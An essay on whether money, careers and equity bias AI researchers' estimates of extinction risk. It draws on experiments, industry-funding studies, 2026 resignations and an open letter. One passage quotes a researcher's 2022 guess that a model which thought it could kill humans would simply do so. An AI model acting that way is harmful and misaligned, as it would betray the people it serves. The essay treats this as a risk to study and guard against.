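Qureshi says that 80,000 Hours sees many people drawn to jobs at AI companies because they sincerely want to influence how AI develops. These jobs can also pay extremely well. Sun thinks technical safety work now has money, social support and the respect of other researchers, whereas independent policy work and journalism pay less and can attract ridicule. A well-paid job in San Francisco might be where an effective altruist would do the most good, but she also has some self-interested reason to hope that it is.

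Many safety researchers also trained in machine learning and enjoy it. A long pause in AI development could take that work away from them, as it would from their colleagues who work on capabilities. One safety researcher at Google DeepMind says that reducing existential risk is a fairly large part of his motivation, but far from all of it.

Some people who worry about AI also want to live longer. When Bostrom spoke at the Royal Society in 2015, Khatchadourian noticed a leather band around Bostrom's ankle, engraved with the contact details of Alcor, a cryonics facility in Arizona. Bostrom pays Alcor to freeze his body when he dies, in the hope that future technology will revive him.

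## Checking how often self-interest changes what people believe

AI researchers and effective altruists both have careers that could affect what they believe about existential risk from AI. Before suspecting either group of bias, it helps to know how often interests change beliefs elsewhere, and by how much. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that assign interests at random. In ordinary life people choose their jobs, so a lawyer who believes in her client may have taken the case because she already believed in him.

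### Debaters who drew their side by lot

At international debating competitions, debaters are assigned at random to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this random assignment as an experiment at four tournaments, with 473 debaters from 58 countries. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before speaking.

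Some questions were about facts. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one question was whether more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. If so, that would help the proposing side. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

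| What debaters judged | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that convenient facts are true | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that one side wins most other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Gift to a charity, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

The debaters had held their new positions for a quarter of an hour, and accurate answers to the first two questions could win them money. They still leaned towards whatever suited their side. The first two gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation each, while the gap in gifts before the debate was small enough to be chance. (The apparent growth in the second row is partly due to the fact that only the online tournaments repeated that question, and the gap there was already 6.9 points.)

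Adjudicators, who had no side, gave answers between those of the two sides. Comparing the debaters with them suggests that both sides moved about equally, so each side accounts for 3 or 4 points of the 7-point gap.

Hearing an hour of opposing arguments didn't remove the bias, and most of it remained the next day. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of debating, compared with 10 for the rest, but the experienced debaters were just as overconfident about their side's chances.

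Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether money would make people more careful by offering a prize of €5 for some questions and €50 for others at the online tournaments. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but chance could explain a fall of that size. The larger prize therefore didn't clearly reduce the bias, but with only 277 debaters in this part of the experiment, it could still have removed up to 70% of the factual gap.

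The larger prize was also a rather weak test. A debater who reported a probability of *r* percent won the prize with probability

1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²,

where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. If her side shifts her belief by 3.5 points, her expected chance of winning falls by 0.035², or about 0.1%. With a prize of €50 that costs her 6 cents. Schwardmann and colleagues put the loss at €2 by comparing the debaters' winnings with the adjudicators', but adjudicators may just have known more. Either amount is trivial beside a salary.

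The debaters spent their preparation time thinking of arguments for their own side, and then partly failed to allow for having hardly looked for arguments on the other. This mistake doesn't seem to have involved any dramatic self-deception. Someone who spends years thinking about what AI could do for medicine could make it too, as could someone who spends years thinking of ways that AI could kill everyone.

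### Litigants who read the same file

In a well-known series of bargaining experiments, pairs of students play the two sides of a lawsuit. A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000, and both players read the same 27 pages of evidence. Each guesses how much a real judge awarded, says what a fair settlement would be, and then negotiates with the other. If they can't agree, the judge's award stands. They negotiate without knowing that it was $30,560.

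*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a version with 98 MBA students, who earned money or points towards a grade for accurate guesses. In the 26 pairs who simply played the game, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, a gap of more than two-thirds of the award.

The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. This cut the gap to $4,676, and all but one of the pairs settled, compared with 65% of the pairs who made no list. These players were also told that the judge's decision often comes as an unpleasant surprise to litigants, so some may have adjusted their guesses because of this hint rather than because they had thought harder. Even so, this simple exercise might remove most of the bias.

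Warning people about the bias helped much less. In earlier experiments that Babcock and colleagues describe, players who had learned about the bias didn't make better guesses. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes another version, from 1995, in which some players learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Everyone could earn an extra $1 for a guess within $5,000 of the award. Knowing their side while they read made the players' guesses diverge much more, by about 0.9 of a standard deviation. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from people evaluating information selectively.

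In both versions, the bias persisted even when participants could earn some money for accuracy. But neither experiment compared larger rewards with smaller ones, so we can't tell what effect large rewards would have had.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found effects in the same direction but much smaller. The effect on guesses about the judge fell to about 0.4 of a standard deviation, according to a table in *Self-Persuasion*. The effect on whether pairs settled was so small that one of the study's statistical tests favoured no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. Readers who know only the 1995 result will probably overestimate the bias by a factor of two.

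The debating study suggests a similar correction. Its average effect, counting the charity question, was about a fifth of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. Some of the difference may arise because journals prefer striking results, and some because experimenters choose disputes that leave plenty of room for bias.

The timing result is the most relevant to AI. A student who studies the arguments about extinction before she has any stake in the field is like a player who reads the file before learning which side she is on. Someone who first encounters the arguments three years into a job at a laboratory, or at a meeting of an effective altruism group where all her friends are worried, is like a player who already knows her side.

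### Tobacco money and drug money

Experiments use small stakes for short periods. People in some professions have depended for decades on employers with an interest in what they conclude, but they were not randomly assigned to those employers.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. The odds of concluding that passive smoking was harmless were 88 times higher for reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* says these reviews were 88 times more likely to reach that conclusion, which can't be quite right, because it would mean that at most 1 in 88 of the independent reviews did. If 10% of independent reviews found passive smoking harmless, for example, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91% of the reviews by people with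 industry ties did.

That is still a very large difference, and honest uncertainty about the science explains it poorly, because such uncertainty should also have turned up among scientists without tobacco money. The evidence did leave room for doubt about some diseases. A much later assessment, *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, puts the increase in lung cancer risk at 37%, with an uncertainty range that includes no increase.

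Funding can change scientists' opinions, but companies can also choose to fund scientists who already agree with them. Suppose that 20 of 100 scientists sincerely believe that passive smoking is harmless, and a tobacco company then hires 15 of those 20 and 3 of the other 80. Now 15 of the 18 hired scientists say it's harmless, compared with 5 of the 82 others. That is an odds ratio of 77, even though none of the scientists changed their minds.

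Funding sometimes shapes conclusions too. Philip Morris paid an author to review the causes of sudden infant death syndrome, and he originally concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how company executives successfully encouraged him to call its role less well established. He may have changed his text without changing his mind, so even this case could be concealment rather than motivated belief.

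Drug research provides larger samples and much smaller differences. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 of 100 sponsored ones would.

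Some of this may be innocent, since a company knows a lot about its own drugs and can drop the bad ones before paying for a large trial. Cochrane found no sign that sponsored studies used worse methods by the standard measures, and found that they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

Innocent explanations account less well for the gap between results and conclusions. Conclusions matched results only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. If sponsors choose promising drugs to test, their results should be better, but this shouldn't make authors describe a given result more generously.

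*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* shows the same pattern in animal experiments. Company-sponsored studies found smaller benefits than independent ones, yet 18 of 19 drew conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent studies. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

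Research on artificial sweeteners offers a neater test, because sweetener makers have commercial rivals. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* looked at reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Of 22 reviews by authors with financial ties to the food industry, 18 were favourable to sweeteners. Competitors of the sweetener industry had funded the other four. A general liking for processed food wouldn't explain this pattern, because the conclusions matched the interests of the particular funder. As with tobacco, though, each industry may have picked authors who already agreed with it.

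Studies don't always find an association between industry sponsorship and favourable results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted eleven such studies in surgery, of which five found an association and six didn't. More recent work mostly finds one. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. *Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier study of 100 orthopaedic trials in which about 85% of the industry-funded trials were favourable, a significantly higher share than among the others.

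The choice of industry to compare with AI therefore matters a lot. Yampolskiy chose tobacco, where the odds ratio was 88. In the drug example above, the change from 60 to 80 favourable conclusions gives an odds ratio of only 2.7. The tobacco reviewers were defending an old product against an accusation. Most AI researchers, like most drug researchers, are trying to make a new product work, and nobody hired them for their opinions about its dangers, so the drug figure is probably the better starting point for them. The tobacco figure may better suit consultants whom an AI company pays to write about whether AI is dangerous.

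### Why self-interest seems stronger than it is

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) argued that people overestimate how much self-interest drives others. In one study, they asked people whether they would give blood with and without payment, and what they thought others would do. People overestimated how much payment mattered to others. In another study, people overestimated how much smokers and nonsmokers differed over smoking restrictions.

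These findings have held up better than the bargaining experiment. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Lyu, Ho and colleagues, 2021) repeated both studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons. The overestimate was nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation for blood donation in each country, and about 0.8 for smoking.

The blood donation result is weak because people may not admit how much they would like the money. If so, their predictions about others might be more accurate than their statements about themselves. The smoking result is harder to dismiss because it compares predictions with the opinions that smokers and nonsmokers expressed, and smokers had little reason to hide their opposition to smoking rules.

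Chip Heath (1999) found a similar error about work. People thought that others cared more about pay and job security, relative to things like learning new skills, than those others said they did. The claim that AI researchers are in it for the money resembles this belief, as does the claim that people warn about AI to attract donations. People tend to find such claims obvious even when they are exaggerated.

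None of this rules out self-interest as an influence. Smokers, for example, object to smoking restrictions more than nonsmokers do. Political scientists have argued for decades about how much people's interests affect their opinions. In the early 1990s, David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed surveys of American opinion and concluded that people's material interests usually do little to predict their views on policy. The main exceptions were cases where the personal stakes were large and clear.

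Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban think this understates the role of interests. Part of their objection is statistical. Suppose a woman has no health insurance, joins a party that promises to provide it, and supports public insurance. If a researcher compares her only with other members of her party, most of whom support it too, her lack of insurance will seem to make no difference. But it may be the reason she joined the party. Weeden and Kurzban also count interests beyond income, including those people have in how others conduct their family and sexual lives.

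Weeden and Kurzban are right that holding political party constant can hide the effect of interests, but leaving party out can exaggerate that effect, since people also join parties for other reasons. The same problem would arise in studying AI researchers. If a researcher's career led her to friends who laugh at talk of extinction, comparing her only with others in that circle would hide her career's effect on her beliefs. If we ignored the circle, we would attribute to her career opinions she may have picked up at university.

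Sears and Funk's exceptions suggest that self-interest would influence an AI researcher's view of a rule that would close her laboratory more than it would influence her estimate of p(doom), because the rule would have a large and clear effect on her and the estimate by itself would not. In the University College London survey, respondents from industry and academia gave similar answers about training data, which suggests that self-interest can have only a modest influence even on views about rules.

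Self-interest may also influence choices more than judgments. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) found in four studies that people choose procedures, such as ways of settling a dispute, according to what they expect to gain, but afterwards judge the procedure mainly by the treatment they received. The self-interest argument depends on interests affecting researchers' judgments about the risk, which is harder to show than an effect on which job they take.

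### What carries over to AI researchers

The debaters and litigants had to win an argument, but most AI researchers never have to argue about extinction. The experiments therefore apply most directly to the minority who do so in public, including executives who assure legislators that their products are safe and campaigners who tell legislators that everyone will die. An engineer who makes models run faster has a stake in AI's success, but she doesn't need to persuade anyone about extinction.

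The question of whether AI will cause human extinction does leave plenty of room for bias. The debaters were answering factual questions with known answers, and the litigants were guessing a number a judge had already written down. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that more complicated disputes produced more self-serving judgments, and few disputes are more complicated than this one. Litigants who go to trial often might also learn from their disappointments, but nobody can learn that way from human extinction or be rewarded afterward for having predicted it.

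However, the effects found in experiments are too small to explain much of the field's opinion unless bias is far stronger among AI researchers. If a debater's side moves her from 50% to 46.5%, it multiplies her odds by 0.87. The same multiplication would lower a p(doom) of 5% to 4.4%, and even a shift five times as large would only lower it to about 2.5%. To lower 20% to 5%, self-interest would have to divide the odds by nearly 5, which is like moving a debater from 50% to 17%.

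This comparison is rough. Self-interest may not affect probability estimates near zero the way it affects those near 50%, and ten years in a career may well change beliefs more than fifteen minutes spent on a debate motion. But if self-interest has cut researchers' estimates to a quarter of what they should be, its effect is much larger than the one the debating study found.

AI also differs from a bad drug in that a catastrophe would kill the researchers who underestimated the danger, whereas a drug researcher who deceives herself mostly puts patients at risk. One might therefore expect AI researchers to be more careful.

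The danger to their own lives gives most AI researchers less incentive to judge the risk correctly than it seems to. If AI does kill an ordinary employee, it will almost certainly do so whatever she believed, so she has almost nothing to gain from knowing whether she ought to quit. The debaters had more to gain from answering a €50 question correctly, and they were still biased.

Personal danger can even make people less willing to face the facts. Schwardmann and colleagues mention two studies in which some people avoided tests for serious diseases, apparently to spare themselves anxiety, even though knowing the result might have helped them survive. A researcher who fears for her children may likewise find it comforting to think that the risk is tiny, even if she has no shares in an AI company.

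The head of a leading laboratory has a better reason to get the answer right, because his decisions could noticeably change his own risk of dying. He also has the most money and status at stake, and he spends much of his time persuading investors, employees and governments, the same activity that biased the debaters. We can't tell from the experiments which of these pressures is stronger, because no experiment gave anyone a large personal reason to be right.

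## Comparing AI researchers whose incentives differ

AI researchers already have very different amounts of money at stake, and a few have given up large sums. Comparing their views can rule out some of the simpler explanations based on greed. But they chose their jobs and when to leave them, so the comparison is a poor substitute for an experiment that assigns AI company shares at random and measures the effect on people's opinions, which nobody has run.

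### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Resignations by safety researchers had become fairly common, but Coxon's research was the kind that makes models more capable.

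AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) only after a fixed period of service. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six for his first equity to vest. If he had stayed two more months, he would have owned part of a company whose huge share sale could come as early as mid-October, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

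In the earlier example, an ordinary employee who quits gains about $1 worth of personal safety, and quitting two months sooner would gain her far less. So even though we don't know how much that first equity was worth, a selfish researcher who had decided to leave would have waited for the shares, unless she wanted something other than money.

An altruist might also have waited, then given the money away. But leaving early let Coxon answer anyone who suspected him of marketing. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He evidently understood that people tend to give more weight to a statement against interest, meaning one that makes the speaker lose money, status or position.

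He still has equity in OpenAI, so he isn't entirely disinterested. If frightening claims about AI make investors more eager to invest, his warning may even have made him richer. But he also wrote that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Such a ban would presumably lower OpenAI's share price, so he was probably arguing against his own financial interest.

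Accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. TechSpot (2026) reports that he moved there from OpenAI in July 2026, so he would have been there ten weeks at most and still about four months from his first equity. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". A short stay makes Coxon a weaker witness to what Anthropic's executives say in private, but it matters less for his view of the technology, which he had been helping to build for three years.

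His reasons were mostly about competition. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing because they expected everyone else to be less responsible. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

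### The replies from Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, replied that Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said that companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

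Dario Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei had just published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, but he wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concludes that "the disagreement was never about the danger". That goes a little too far, since two people can call a danger serious and still disagree about how large it is, or about whether Anthropic makes it larger or smaller.

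The approaching share sale made these warnings look like marketing to some people, but Hubinger had been giving them for years. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that a model that thought it could kill us would simply do so. The talk predates both Claude and Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. The column discloses that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, but readers can check the talk's date. Hubinger therefore didn't invent the belief for investors, although a sincere belief can still be good publicity.

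Marks says senior employees are the most worried. They usually own more equity, so if money made people less worried, they should be the least worried. But Marks was giving his impression, not survey results, so we can't be sure he's right. If he is right, it may be because senior staff have seen alarming models that others haven't, joined when the company was smaller and more preoccupied with safety, or are already rich enough to say what they think.

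### Which explanations fit

These statements count heavily against the simple explanation that people build AI because they don't believe in the danger, since Hubinger, Marks and Amodei all say they believe in it. Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't explain their choice either, and neither does motivated belief as the prediction table describes it, where a person's interests lead them to a sincere low estimate of the risk.

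The views of a handful of people don't show what the typical AI researcher thinks. Coxon and Marks also describe many of their colleagues, but mainly those at the company where one would most expect to find such views.

Concealment fits Coxon's account of executives who express fear in private and choose calmer words for the press. It doesn't fit Hubinger well, because he gave his p(doom) in public and was still leading his team two days later. Admitting to a high p(doom) doesn't seem to end careers, at least at Anthropic.

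Coxon and Marks' own explanation is a coordination failure, in which each company would prefer a general slowdown but won't slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would do better if they all stopped.

Someone selfish who fears death faces a prisoner's dilemma only if rivals are almost certain to go ahead. The very rich executive in the earlier example would accept at most a 0.07% risk of death to double her consumption, and she thinks a launch carries a 20% risk of extinction. Her launch adds to that risk only if no rival would launch something equally dangerous anyway. She should therefore hold back unless she thinks the chance of that is below 0.35% (0.07 ÷ 20), which means being more than 99.6%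 sure that a rival would launch. Commercial pressure alone is therefore a weak explanation for why an executive who believes in a risk that large would go ahead. If she does, she probably also believes that her company will handle the technology better than its rivals would, or she wants influence more than money.

The belief that one's own company is the safest may itself be the product of motivated reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends partly on "the incentives that the people are under". He wasn't surprised that companies conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race.

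Researchers' views of rival laboratories are a more plausible place to look for bias than their p(doom). A researcher who lowered their estimate of the risk from 20% to 5% would still have an alarming job, but believing that they are more responsible than their rivals lets them keep the 20% estimate and do the job with a clear conscience. If staff at three laboratories each believe that their own is the most responsible, at least two of the three groups are wrong. The paranoia that Coxon described is what we'd expect if people needed to believe that their rivals were worse.

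### Leaving Google and OpenAI

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

Hinton's wish to speak freely fits the idea that researchers conceal their fears while employed. But his estimate of the risk rose while Google was still paying him, which counts against the view that a salary controls belief. His concern also seems to have outweighed the appeal of discovery, which he had once given as his reason for carrying on. How much money he gave up by leaving isn't public, but he was 75 and had sold a start-up to Google years before, so he could probably afford it.

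Kokotajlo's case is clearer evidence because he stood to lose more. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. Futurism quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It forbade them ever to criticise the company or to say that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

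Kokotajlo refused to sign. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that the equity was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked what this meant, he confirmed that he had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. Signing would therefore have left his family nearly seven times as rich as refusing did.

Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, wasn't sure yet what he'd say, and was "a bit scared of media attention". He doesn't sound like someone hoping to become famous. Sam Altman later said that OpenAI was fixing its exit paperwork, so the loss may not have been final, but Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

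Most of the others signed. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a second article by Piper, who reviewed two cases in which people had seven days to decide. These contracts are some of the best evidence of concealment in the industry, because OpenAI was in effect paying for silence. But they don't show how many people had complaints to conceal, since a former employee with none would have signed too and lost nothing by it. So the silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is almost no evidence of what they believed.

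| Who left | What it cost | What softened the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Google, 2023 | A senior post and its salary | Already wealthy and famous, and near the end of his career |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | As far as he knew, about 85% of his family's wealth | Freedom to criticise, and the respect of people who share his worries |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | His first Anthropic equity, two months away by his account | OpenAI equity, and a vast audience |

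These sacrifices are good evidence that all three meant what they said, but much weaker evidence that they were right, since people have given up fortunes for false beliefs.

### What leaving can pay

People who publicly criticize their employer when they leave are unusual. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had gone from about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence to about 16. He suspected that many of those who left shared his worries, but said he couldn't speak for all of them. Such departures leave a less worried staff behind, as the selection explanation predicts, but about 14 people are too few to change the average opinion at a large company much.

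The industry employs so many thousands of people that we should expect a few to give up money for almost any opinion. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of equity that he couldn't yet sell. The next morning he announced that the leading laboratories were overvalued. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reports that Ho advised his former colleagues to sell if they could, because he thought the price could plausibly fall by half, which would cost him about $350,000.

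Ho also doubts recursive self-improvement, the process Coxon fears, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He thinks models are poor at choosing experiments and recognising which results matter. He and Coxon both talked down their own shares but reached opposite conclusions about where AI is going. Neither gave up every interest, though. Ho was starting a company to sell laboratories the data to teach models this kind of judgment about experiments and results, so it suited him to think they lacked it.

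Leaving can also bring fame. Coxon's announcement got 169 million views within five days, according to paddo. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had got about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Coxon could hardly have expected 28 times as many views as Leike, who was far more senior. But he certainly wanted attention. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before his own post appeared. Either vanity or fear could have led him to arrange that.

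The size of the audience is not evidence either way. Lichtenberg attributes it partly to public anger about data centres and partly to an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, acknowledge that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

Supporters may offer money as well. In the LessWrong discussion, simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety should give Kokotajlo some money or social reward, to encourage others to refuse such agreements. This might well free more people to speak, but if researchers expect a donor to replace half of what they lose, their sacrifice is only half as much evidence of how strongly they hold their views.

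Existing wealth has a similar effect. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. A new graduate with rent to pay often can't risk annoying an employer the way someone with $20 million can. Senior staff may therefore sound more worried than junior staff even if both groups have the same fears.

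### People who signed and stayed

Most worried researchers don't resign. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the request for tools to slow down AI. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

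The signatories included senior people at AI companies. akrolsmir lists Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement.

Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three employers and compared each count with the number of staff that employer had on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi gives the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

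| Employer | Signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff totals presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. The 96% who didn't sign may have disagreed, not seen the statement in time, or disliked petitions.

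Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, although both groups were waiting for an enormous share sale. This makes it hard to argue that the prospect of wealth stops people from signing. But Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so its employees risked little by signing too, and some may have found it more comfortable than not signing.

The statement shows most clearly that someone can keep building AI and still want a limit that applies to everybody. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so people must coordinate to slow the race. His colleague Geoff Penington said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, "and right now I kind of wish it was harder". That wish is easier to explain if he would rather not be in a race than if he wants only money and discoveries.

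The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky answered the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports this along with two other common objections, that China wouldn't wait and that big companies want rules to keep out smaller ones. Sinofsky's point is fair to the chief executives, who could each slow down a large part of the field, but unfair to most of the other signatories. OpenAI, for example, would carry on if Penington stopped work.

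The statement isn't a good measure of anyone's p(doom). It never mentions extinction, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares, quoted by thezvi, complains that it is "softpedaling" and that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security failures while signatories think of the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. So someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have signed.

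Robert O'Callahan says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed the statement because he agrees with it, and that the signatories he knows are sincere. He suspects that people who accuse them of ulterior motives are partly afraid that the warnings might be true. This reply is slightly unfortunate because it answers one unproven claim about motives with another.

### Comparing whole groups

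We can't learn from individual stories how much money matters on average. To estimate that, we'd want to compare large groups of researchers who differ in what they stand to gain and in little else. The comparisons we have fall well short of this.

The large surveys found little difference between industry and academia, but few of their industry respondents work at a leading laboratory, where equity is concentrated. Academics can also own shares, consult for companies or hope for a job at one.

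Comparing safety staff with capabilities staff at the same company would be better in one way, because both groups hold equity in the same business, so a difference in how worried they are would need another explanation. The obvious explanation is that people who choose safety work are usually worried before they start, which may also be why the safety researchers in Field's survey were more worried than people in industry.

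People also choose their employers. Newton writes that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talent, gives staff purpose and sometimes drives them away. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains why he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He had led a team there that studied how AI might develop and how badly it might turn out, so if he is worried about AI now, the worry didn't begin at Anthropic.

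Self-selection of this kind can hide an effect of money. Suppose everyone who joins Anthropic puts the risk at 30% and a few years of holding equity lowers this to 20%, while everyone who joins another company starts at 5% and stays there. Equity would have cut the Anthropic staff's estimates by a third, but a survey would still find them four times as high as the others', and we might conclude that equity has no effect.

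A share sale could allow a before-and-after comparison of employees' views. Some companies let eligible staff sell shares to investors in occasional tender offers. Staff elsewhere have to wait for a public listing and then for the end of a lock-up period, during which insiders can't sell. If the same people became more worried soon after they could sell, that would suggest that holding unsold shares had made them either less worried or less willing to say so. We don't yet have such a comparison for AI staff, only remarks like Ho's. He was stressed about his own locked-up equity, and suspected that most of his former colleagues went to work and didn't dwell on such questions.

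Even that comparison would depend on knowing which opinion benefits shareholders. Critics say that talk of extinction raises the product's value by making it sound powerful, but such talk could also lower its value by bringing bans and frightening customers. Equity clearly gives people a reason to believe that AI will be powerful, but it's much less clear whether it gives them a reason to believe that AI will be safe.

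### Sceptics with and without a stake

Several people without a stake in AI are sceptical, which should be rare if money were the main source of scepticism. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and suggests that Coxon's workplace had muddled his thinking. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that nobody has specified the hazard precisely, and thinks more mundane harms are far likelier. Benthall also notes that the warnings returned to the news just as the companies prepared to sell shares, but accepts that the worry is much older.

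| | Dismissive of extinction risk | Worried about it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs or works for an AI company | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng | Amodei, Hubinger, Marks |
| Works outside the AI companies | Pinker, Hamiel | Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Soares |

Working outside the companies doesn't make someone impartial. Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* made light of the danger from AI, so changing his mind would be embarrassing. Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their careers on the opposite view. Sceptics in the industry also make accusations about money. Goldman writes that LeCun, Ng and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li thought the focus on extinction was overhyped, and complained that organisations with ties to effective altruism often fund the people promoting it.

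Those three also said in 2024 that artificial general intelligence was decades away. This factual claim looks less plausible after two years of very fast progress. Hinton gave up a similar forecast in 2023, when he still worked for Google. We would learn more about other sceptics' motives from whether they revise their forecasts as the evidence comes in than from a list of their shareholdings.

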